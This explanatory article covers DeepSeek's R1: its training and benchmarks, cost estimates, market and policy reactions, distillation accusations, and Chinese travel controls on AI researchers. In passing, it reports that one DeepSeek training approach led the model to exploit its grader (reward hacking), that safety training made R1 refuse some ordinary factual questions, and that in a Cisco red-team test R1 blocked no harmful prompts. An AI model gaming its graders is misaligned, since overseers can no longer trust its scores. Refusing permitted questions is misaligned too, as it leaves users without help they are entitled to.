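4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Fixed rules scored the reasoning problems, and neural reward models scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The finding that a model can learn to reason from rewards alone applies to R1-Zero. R1, the model most people used, also learned from hundreds of thousands of examples.

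R1 caught up with the December 2024 version of o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1, and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 96.4%. It was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and far behind on a test of short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had difficulty reaching OpenAI's API from mainland China. DeepSeek also reported that R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, because safety training had made it refuse some questions. R1 scored 63.7% on that test, and DeepSeek wrote that it could have scored over 70% without the safety training.

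DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train six smaller models, built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained a base model of that size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored only 47.0%. A developer with modest resources could therefore do better by training a model on R1's output than by repeating R1's method, but would need access to that output.

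### What the release included and left out

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January. In a Chinese press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company said it was "fully disclosing the training techniques". It also said it had dropped its custom licence because non-standard terms burdened developers. It changed its user agreement to let customers train other models on R1's output.

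| | Published by January 2025 | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six distilled models | The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Method | The algorithm, the reward rules and the four stages | Many settings, including ε and β |
| Data | Approximate numbers of examples and how DeepSeek made them | The training questions, the 800,000 examples and V3's training text |
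| Code | Code for running the models | The full training code |
| Failures | A description of two approaches that did not work | The failed runs and their results |
| Cost | Chip hours for V3's final training | R1's own training cost and the total cost of research |

Of the eight models, each distilled version carries both the MIT License and the licence of the model it was built on, either Apache 2.0 or Meta's Llama licence, as Modular notes.

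People who used R1 through DeepSeek's website or API could read its full reasoning. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* observed that some users got more out of the reasoning than the final answer. Another developer would also need this reasoning for distillation, so DeepSeek was giving away something valuable even through hosted access.

DeepSeek later acknowledged, in a statement that Stanford CRFM quotes, that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The company said that it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check this claim, because the company did not publish the data.

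In its general account of its models, DeepSeek defines its open-source commitment as publishing weights, parameters and the code for running them, along with technical reports. The R1 release met that definition. An outside lab could use R1, modify it and try the same method on another model, but it could not repeat DeepSeek's training run.

The two failures that DeepSeek described are still useful to other labs. DeepSeek tried scoring each step of the working instead of only the final answer, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. It also tried a search method from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, that explores many possible continuations. Text allows far more continuations than a board game does, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. It cautioned that others might still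 make both ideas work. DeepSeek did not publish the results of those runs, so readers cannot tell how close it came.

### The $5.6 million figure

The best-known number about R1, $5.576 million, is DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens of training took 180,000 H800 hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000 hours, and the final training of the chat version took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million hours. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour.

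DeepSeek had published the figure with V3, a month before R1. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it by far the most interesting detail of the V3 release and concluded that a company could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. Meta had used 30.84 million hours on H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes as performing no better than V3.

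The designs of Llama 3.1 405B and V3 account for nearly all of the elevenfold gap in chip hours that made some people suspicious. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses. Meta and DeepSeek trained on about the same amount of text, so they did similar amounts of computation per chip hour.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* made a more direct check. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3's pre-training needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations per second, well below an H800's rated speed. Epoch AI concluded that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this kind. DeepSeek could still have misreported them, but it did not need hidden chips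 to train V3 as it described.

The number is far less informative about what V3 cost to develop. DeepSeek stated that the number excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and, apparently, the training of the R1-series model that helped to teach V3. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so the rental price is an accounting convention, not a bill it paid. Interconnects warned readers not to treat the cost of the last training run as the cost of a frontier model.

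The cost of R1's own training, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, is also missing. Since R1 starts from V3-Base, the two training costs should be added together, which gives about $5.9 million.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. It believed the company had access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many of Nvidia's less powerful H20 chips on order. Dylan Patel, the firm's chief analyst, had earlier guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the same generation. These figures are outside estimates, and High-Flyer also used the hardware for trading. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged having 10,000 older A100 chips and the 2,048 H800s it used to train V3.

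The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures are compatible, because $1.6 billion is the price of a stock of equipment and $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent part of it for less than two months. If DeepSeek and High-Flyer did have 20,000 H800s and H100s, V3's final training would have used less than 2% of those chips' annual capacity.

How much of the remaining capacity went into research is unknown. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research and development computing at two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai. It based the estimate on disclosures the companies made as they prepared to go public in January 2026.

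## How markets and governments reacted to R1

DeepSeek released R1 around noon on Monday, 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was hearing comments on the government's draft annual work report. Geopolitechs notes that nobody else there came from a language-model company. The other guests included bankers, a robotics expert and a champion gymnast. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang had stayed almost entirely out of public view until then, apart from two interviews with 暗涌Waves.

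ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* took the meeting as a sign that top policymakers had officially noticed DeepSeek. But they must have invited Liang before R1 came out, so they were not responding to its success. More likely they knew of the price war that V2 had started in 2024, or of V3.

American technology companies announced larger budgets that week. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate, a data-centre venture that would start at $100 billion and might reach $500 billion. On Friday, 24 January, Meta said it would raise its capital spending by about half, to as much as $65 billion, and its shares rose to a record.

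### The fall of 27 January

The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* put the loss in market value at $589 billion, more than twice the one-day record for an American company that Nvidia had set the September before. Reuters's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, by Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, put it at $593 billion. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%, and the Nasdaq 100, which has more technology companies, fell about 3%.

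The losses were very uneven. The table combines figures from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* and Milwaukee Independent.

| Company | Relevant business | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity generation | −28.3% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17.0% |
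| SoftBank | Investment, including Stargate | −8.3% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7% |
| Alphabet | AI models and cloud computing | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and a stake in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media and open-weight models | +1.9% |

Companies that sell chips or electricity to data centres generally lost the most, while Amazon and Meta, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, gained slightly. Milwaukee Independent counted 351 S&P 500 companies whose shares rose that day, so the sell-off was not general. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, cautions that companies were reporting their earnings at the time and that the figures do not isolate DeepSeek's effect. Still, no other news seems likely to explain why a power producer and a chip designer both fell sharply.

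### Whether cheaper models need fewer chips

Investors had valued Nvidia on the assumption that AI companies would keep buying more of its chips. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for under $6 million. It charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. If other companies could match this efficiency, they might cancel some chip orders, and data centres would need less electricity. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that DeepSeek might disrupt a business model that "relies on high end chips and extensive computing power and hence energy".

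Some coverage made DeepSeek's cost saving look larger than it was. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, compared DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million, which covered only V3's final training, with what OpenAI had reportedly spent to develop o1.

The main objection to the investors' reasoning was that people use more of a thing when it becomes cheaper. Total demand for chips is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing power each task needs. If each task needs a tenth as much, demand falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. If usage grows by more than that, efficiency increases total consumption, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

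Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, made a similar argument about training in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He imagined a model that costs $10 million to train and solves 40% of important coding tasks. A discovery that doubles efficiency would let a company train an equally good model for $5 million. Amodei argued that in practice companies spend at least as much as before and train a better model, because better models are worth so much.

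Amodei also thought V3's cost was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, and he judged V3 to be about as far behind the leading American models as if they had been trained at half the cost. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. Amodei wrote that even DeepSeek's own figure was at best in line with this trend, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

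Amodei had a commercial interest in playing down a competitor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an even more obvious commercial interest when he said in February that investors had misunderstood R1. He argued that refining models after their initial training would still take a great deal of computing power (Fortune, 2025).

Events so far have supported the view that cheaper models would not reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. Weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later. These figures show that demand for chips did not fall, but they do not prove that cheap models caused the growth, since newer kinds of model also use more tokens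 for each task.

Investors changed their minds well before those results came in. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% on 28 January, and on 18 February they traded above $143, higher than just before the fall (The Japan Times, 2025). The big technology companies had kept to their spending plans.

### Why the reaction came late

The market fell a week after DeepSeek released R1, a delay that Bicheno (2025) called "a bit odd" in *AI incumbents wrestle with their DeepSeek hangovers*. DeepSeek had published the cost figure even earlier, with V3 in December. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and wrote that it should have attracted attention a month earlier, as it had at Anthropic. He thought R1 was much less interesting as engineering and essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

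By 27 January, many ordinary people had tried DeepSeek's model. Over the preceding weekend, the company's free app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to Fortune (2025). Users could read R1's reasoning but only o1's answer, and Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention. Taboga adds that outside analyses of the model had also had time to circulate.

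Interest spread far beyond people who work on AI. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) covers groups of users on the social network Bluesky, from AI researchers to marine biologists. Posts about DeepSeek surged in many of these groups at nearly the same time, and reached a higher peak than posts about any other model family in the study between January 2025 and August 2026.

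People do not always notice a capability when it is published. Anyone could have downloaded V3 and read about its cost in December, but most investors apparently did neither. Rival labs were better informed and would have known how strong DeepSeek was even if its app had never become popular.

### Washington and the chip controls

On the day of the market fall, President Trump told a meeting of House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also said that cheaper methods could be good for the United States: "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less". The Hill reported both remarks. Trump had announced Stargate a few days earlier. Meyer (2025) judged that DeepSeek had caught the administration off guard.

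A more detailed argument began over the export controls on chips. DeepSeek had come close to the best American models despite the controls, and Bloomberg's report on the market fall suggested that Chinese engineers had found a way around them by using limited resources more efficiently. Nvidia indicated that DeepSeek had not broken the rules. If so, better enforcement would not have stopped DeepSeek.

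Amodei replied that the controls were designed to keep China from getting millions of chips, not to keep a few tens of thousands from a single company. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that the controls could keep that many chips from China, because smugglers can conceal a billion dollars' worth of trade but hardly a hundred billion. Amodei accepted reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Some were H800s that it had probably received before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023, and others were H20s, which were still legal. Any H100s must have come from smugglers.

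This is a reasonable defence of the policy's long-term aim. But Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies. If so, the controls had not held the company back much by January 2025, and R1 was a poor test of what a Chinese lab could do under tight restrictions. However, Liang's complaint in 2024 that chip bans were DeepSeek's main problem suggests that they were already having some effect.

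Some members of Congress concluded that the controls should be stricter. On 30 January the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the national security adviser to consider controls on the chips that DeepSeek relied on, and to tighten checks on shipments through third countries (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). DeepSeek had named the type and number of its chips in its report, whereas Chinese supercomputing centres had stopped submitting their best machines to the TOP500, apparently because they feared a response of this kind.

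### OpenAI's accusation and its second thoughts

On 28 January David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The next day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek. OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

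O'Brien and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot* that neither Sacks nor OpenAI gave specific evidence. DeepSeek later acknowledged that V3's training data contained OpenAI-generated text, which could explain some resemblance between the two companies' models. That text came from web pages, and DeepSeek's statement does not settle whether it also extracted answers through an API, possibly in breach of OpenAI's terms.

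Distillation also does not fully explain R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it through the API. DeepSeek says R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions from any other model, though text from OpenAI's models could still have improved V3-Base. In February 2026, Anthropic made the more specific accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

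While OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of copying, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reconsidering how much the company should publish. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January, a user asked whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. Altman replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," and said the company needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that this was not its highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also quotes his prediction that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years.

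OpenAI released two open-weight models that August, its first in years. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller hosted models. Goldman (2025) observed in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI still kept its most valuable technology private. DeepSeek was probably only part of the reason for the change. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify a fully closed approach as its lead shrank.

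### Restrictions in other countries

Several governments soon restricted DeepSeek. Australia banned its products from federal government systems on 4 February. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists Italy, Taiwan and South Korea among the governments that had blocked or banned the app, at least on official devices. In the United States, NASA and the Navy told staff not to use it. The Czech government restricted it in the state administration that July.

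CSIS objected to DeepSeek partly because it stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, and because its login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States had banned. CSIS also considered the model unsafe. In a test by the network equipment company Cisco, DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86%. CSIS wanted the US government to ban DeepSeek under the law that Congress had passed against TikTok.

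The data objection applies to hosted access. A hospital or ministry can run R1 on its own computers without sending anything to China, and an app ban does not prevent this. The safety objection also applies to the weights, which people around the world have already downloaded, so it is harder for governments to act on. Taboga therefore argues for separate rules for remote services and for models that customers run themselves, with independent testing for risks in the weights.

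### Official favour in China

On 17 February Xi Jinping held a meeting in Beijing with heads of private companies, the first such high-level meeting since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of the guests than in 2018. Liang attended but was not among the six who spoke. Sinocism noted that state television showed Xi shaking his hand.

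The government wanted to restore confidence among private businesses after its 2021 crackdown on technology companies and private education, and DeepSeek was useful for this. China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* says that R1's success had already changed the mood and that Chinese shares in Hong Kong were rising strongly. Analysts called Xi's symposium a "symbolic" end to the crackdown, according to Fortune (2025), although officials had in practice stopped it years before.

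Local governments were by then competing to use R1. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected the model to its computer systems in early February for more than 20,000 civil servants, and another district, Futian, introduced 70 "AI employees" on 18 February, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Senior officials in several cities instructed staff to use DeepSeek, according to TRT World's *China adopts DeepSeek artificial intelligence in local governments, ports* (2025), which cited the South China Morning Post. Li (2025) reported in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that by 26 February the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and China National Offshore Oil, along with other state energy companies, had installed DeepSeek's models on private systems.

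*PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. "Fully" probably overstates what many of them had done in a few weeks. In Guiyang, for example, the first uses were a chatbot for questions about city services, a telephone hotline and an emergency dispatch system. The central government had not announced whether it would adopt the model, so much of the rush seems to have come from local officials eager to follow a national success.

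Open weights made this speed possible. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that the best language models had previously been foreign-controlled or closed, which made them expensive or risky for state bodies. Chinese officials thus had a practical reason to value open release, though DeepSeek could instead have supplied its weights only to state customers.

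Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. This fits with Liang's earlier invitation if officials thought DeepSeek promising but did not know how it compared with American labs. After R1's release, they could judge that from the same evidence as investors and rivals, because foreigners were testing the model and American companies were losing market value over it. The release gave DeepSeek prestige that a private demonstration could hardly have brought, but it also made the company important enough for the state to protect. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* soon relayed reports that officials in Zhejiang were screening its potential investors and that some of its staff had to hand in their passports.

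## Travel limits on AI staff and state influence over ownership, 2025 to 2026

The story about DeepSeek's passports was one of several reports, all from anonymous sources, about limits on the travel of Chinese AI staff. The sources variously described advice from officials, a rule inside one company, and a requirement to get government permission. Later articles have often merged these accounts, which makes it hard to tell how far the state itself has gone.

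### Warnings about the United States

The Wall Street Journal published the first report on Friday, 28 February 2025, eleven days after Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. GZERO Media (2025) dates it to Saturday, but Free Malaysia Today's *China tells AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025), a Reuters summary from that day, dates it to Friday.

Chinese authorities were instructing leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as reported in The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). There was no official ban, but GZERO Media describes warnings from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, on their return, tell the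 authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The Decoder adds that the advice covered travel to American allies and applied to executives in other strategically sensitive industries.

The Journal's sources gave two main reasons: officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI, and that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. The second fear had a precedent, since Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive at Washington's request during Trump's first term.

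The summaries include two examples but not the number of people warned. Liang declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another major AI startup cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The cancelled trip is the better evidence, because Liang rarely appeared in public and may simply not have wanted to go. The State Council Information Office, which answers journalists' questions for the Chinese government, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

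### Passports at DeepSeek

On 14 March 2025, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's executives had recently restricted foreign travel for some of the staff who develop its models. Their sources were three people familiar with the company. Two other people told them that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company High-Flyer has its headquarters, had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

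High-Flyer enforced the limit by holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, according to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The stated purpose, quoted in ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, was to prevent leaks of "confidential information that may constitute commercial or even state secrets". According to NDTV, another purpose was to stop important staff from leaving the company. The number of people affected is unknown, but The Decoder put DeepSeek's entire staff at about 130. Neither NDTV's nor ForkLog's account includes a reply from DeepSeek.

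Other outlets soon gave the state a larger role. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opened by stating that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, then attributed the confiscation to High-Flyer two paragraphs later. ForkLog wrote that High-Flyer had been "compelled" to keep the documents. NDTV claimed that Xi's administration had labelled DeepSeek a "national treasure", but Osawa and Liu had used the phrase themselves to describe the company's new status.

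The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, written in May 2026, wrongly dates the start of the controls at DeepSeek to "earlier this year". The Information lists the original article under March 2025, more than a year before. The error makes a gradual change look like a sudden campaign in the spring of 2026.

Officials probably encouraged the passport rule, because the company introduced it at about the time they were warning AI leaders not to travel. None of the accounts identifies an official who ordered High-Flyer to collect passports, however. DeepSeek also had its own reasons for the rule, since after R1 competitors wanted to know how its engineers worked, and many would have liked to hire them.

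### Approval before travel

The evidence that the state itself limits travel is much clearer from May 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) confirms the date, and The Edge Singapore's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reproduces the article. The sources, again anonymous people familiar with the matter, said that startup founders, researchers and executives had learned that they would need approval. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were affected or how senior they had to be. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to its questions.

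The Next Web wrote that, according to Bloomberg, top researchers were being asked to surrender their passports. Bloomberg's article, as reproduced by The Edge Singapore, mentions passports only when describing state-owned companies. The Next Web also wrote that the controls were growing to cover several thousand researchers, a number Bloomberg's article does not support.

State-owned companies in China commonly hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, and the government has for years restricted the travel of nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. People who take those jobs can expect the restrictions. Under the 2026 requirement, officials instead choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, so an engineer at a private company could become subject to it by doing good work. Some private-sector AI engineers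 already had to report their foreign trips, according to Bloomberg's sources, but had not necessarily needed permission.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also needed approval, even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Officials applied the rule to the families of executives whose work they considered vital to national security. It was not a blanket ban, and Bloomberg could not tell whether it covered the relatives of everyone on the list. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) adds that two sources knew of agencies telling several specialists about the family rule, and that officials planned to add people to the list over time.

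### The exit rules of September 2026

New national rules on leaving China had taken effect two weeks before that report. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued them on 31 July, effective 15 September, according to the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026). Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving who has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), sets no maximum length for such a ban, although it limits the article's other exit bans to three years.

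This does not seem to be the legal basis for the approval list, because agencies had begun to require approval by May, months before the regulation existed. Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also point out that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals, and that the authorities may not use it to restrict a person solely because of that person's job or employer. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a briefing from a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for exit bans wherever national security might be at risk, even if no particular law has been broken. The article's wording favours Song and Guan's reading, because it requires a violation as well as a danger. The state secrets law could justify an approval requirement, but only for people in posts that involve secrets.

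The regulation could still matter a great deal to AI researchers, who will have more ways to break the rules if officials add more AI technologies to the export catalogue, as they proposed in October 2026. Song and Guan advise technology companies to consider whether even a conversation abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses these powers only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Some cases may never become public. Article 6 requires officials to tell a person why they are barred from leaving the country and how to challenge the ban, but lets officials withhold this information if disclosing it to the person might affect national security.

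### Secrets, poaching or detention

Bloomberg's sources said the travel controls were meant to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States. DeepSeek and Alibaba make that harder by publishing so much, but neither company publishes everything it knows. DeepSeek withheld R1's training questions and its full training code, and its paper gave only a short account of two approaches that had failed. An engineer who had worked on the model could supply much of the missing detail from memory. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS, an international-studies school in Singapore, said of tighter controls on the movement of talent that "What stops moving is the tacit layer". Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and find hard to write down, so a company can publish a model's weights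 without giving it away.

An American company that hires a Chinese AI engineer can gain both the engineer's skills and the former employer's secrets. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the travel limits were unsurprising when American companies were offering salaries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule on families supports the explanation that the limits are meant to keep staff from being hired away. Spouses and children are unlikely to have technical knowledge to protect, but an executive is less likely to emigrate if the family also needs permission to leave.

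Fear of detention explains the 2025 warnings better than the 2026 controls. It gives officials a reason to keep a well-known founder out of the United States and countries that might make an arrest on its behalf, but much less reason to require approval for every foreign trip or to restrict researchers whom no foreign government would recognise. The fear could extend to relatives, since a detained child would also be a bargaining chip, but this motive does not appear in the accounts of Bloomberg's September report.

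The best explanation for the 2026 controls is therefore that officials want to keep people who have valuable knowledge from leaving for good. Protecting secrets and preventing poaching are largely the same policy when the secrets are in an engineer's head. They would come apart in how officials treat particular requests:

- If detention were the main concern, officials would approve most trips to countries unlikely to arrest someone for the United States.
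- If they mainly feared emigration, they would let an engineer travel alone more readily than with a family, and would care little about video calls with foreign colleagues.
- If they mainly wanted to protect secrets, they would restrict those calls as well, and would relax the limits once a person's knowledge was out of date.

A few dozen approvals and refusals, with destinations, would probably settle the matter. The published accounts contain nothing of the kind.

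heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the controls might also drive away the specialists they are meant to retain. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might have to decide earlier in their careers whether to go abroad. Students who expect to lose the freedom to travel once they become successful have a good reason to leave before then.

### Publishing without travelling

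DeepSeek continued to publish after it restricted staff travel. It described R1's training in *Nature* later in 2025 and released the weights of V4 in 2026. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Travel limits evidently don't prevent companies from releasing open weights, since staff can upload them without leaving China.

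It is harder to tell whether the restricted people still publish, because the reports name almost none of them and outsiders cannot look for them in paper bylines or among the speakers at foreign conferences. Officials could still approve a trip for a researcher to give a single talk. But people go to conferences largely for the conversations, and a traveller who must later tell the authorities about everyone they met will probably speak more carefully. If the limits are reducing openness, the effect may appear in these conversations well before it appears in the number of models or papers.

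### The Manus order

A foreign company can also acquire a Chinese team by buying its employer. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps), started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities demanded that Meta undo the purchase (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

The Financial Times reported that the authorities had already barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. CISTEC dates reports of the ban on the company's chief executive to March. The ban applied to particular people in connection with a particular deal, whereas people on the approval list need permission for any foreign trip. Bloomberg's sources said that the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily connected with Manus, although both were meant to prevent technology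 leaks.

The founders' experience shows that moving a company's headquarters out of China may not free it from Chinese control. Meta was buying Manus, a Singapore company, but people who ran it were in China, where officials could stop them from leaving. That gave the authorities considerable power over the deal.

China's new rules on outbound investment, published on 1 June 2026 and in force from 1 July, also restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A startup that wanted to move its engineers to Singapore, as Manus did, would now have to consider these rules before looking for a buyer.

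### American money

In late April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and several other agencies told leading AI companies not to accept American capital in their coming funding rounds without clearance. The Next Web names Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, a Shanghai model developer, among the companies. It does not give a source for the instruction, and its mistakes about DeepSeek are a reason for caution. But Bloomberg independently reported that Beijing had moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies after the Manus deal, so the general direction of policy is well supported.

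Companies could still ask for clearance under the instruction, but a startup that must wait for several agencies may lose an investor who can put the money elsewhere. According to The Next Web, Moonshot and other startups were also considering moving their legal home from overseas to mainland China, partly because officials had signalled that companies incorporated offshore would find it harder to get approval to list on a domestic stock market.

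A company can keep publishing its weights while facing limits on foreign shareholders. An American investor might gain access to unpublished plans and results, or later help to arrange a sale, while someone who downloads Kimi gets only the model. Officials who want Chinese models to spread abroad but the teams to stay in China could therefore allow downloads and still refuse American investors. The treatment of Manus and the travel controls both fit such a policy, though no public official document sets it out.

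### DeepSeek's first outside investors

Until 2026 High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work, so Zhejiang's screening in 2025 could have had little effect on who owned the company. The screening may have been intended mainly to control meetings, where a visitor could learn about DeepSeek's research without buying a share. Osawa and Liu attributed the screening to the province. NDTV and others went further, reporting that the central government had a direct role in choosing DeepSeek's investors.

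Control over investors mattered more once DeepSeek needed outside money. On 17 April 2026 The Information reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that the company was in talks to raise outside capital for the first time, at a valuation above $10 billion. Five days later it reported, citing four people, that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest and that DeepSeek now wanted a valuation above $20 billion. DeepSeek was reportedly raising money because of the cost of competing to develop leading models.

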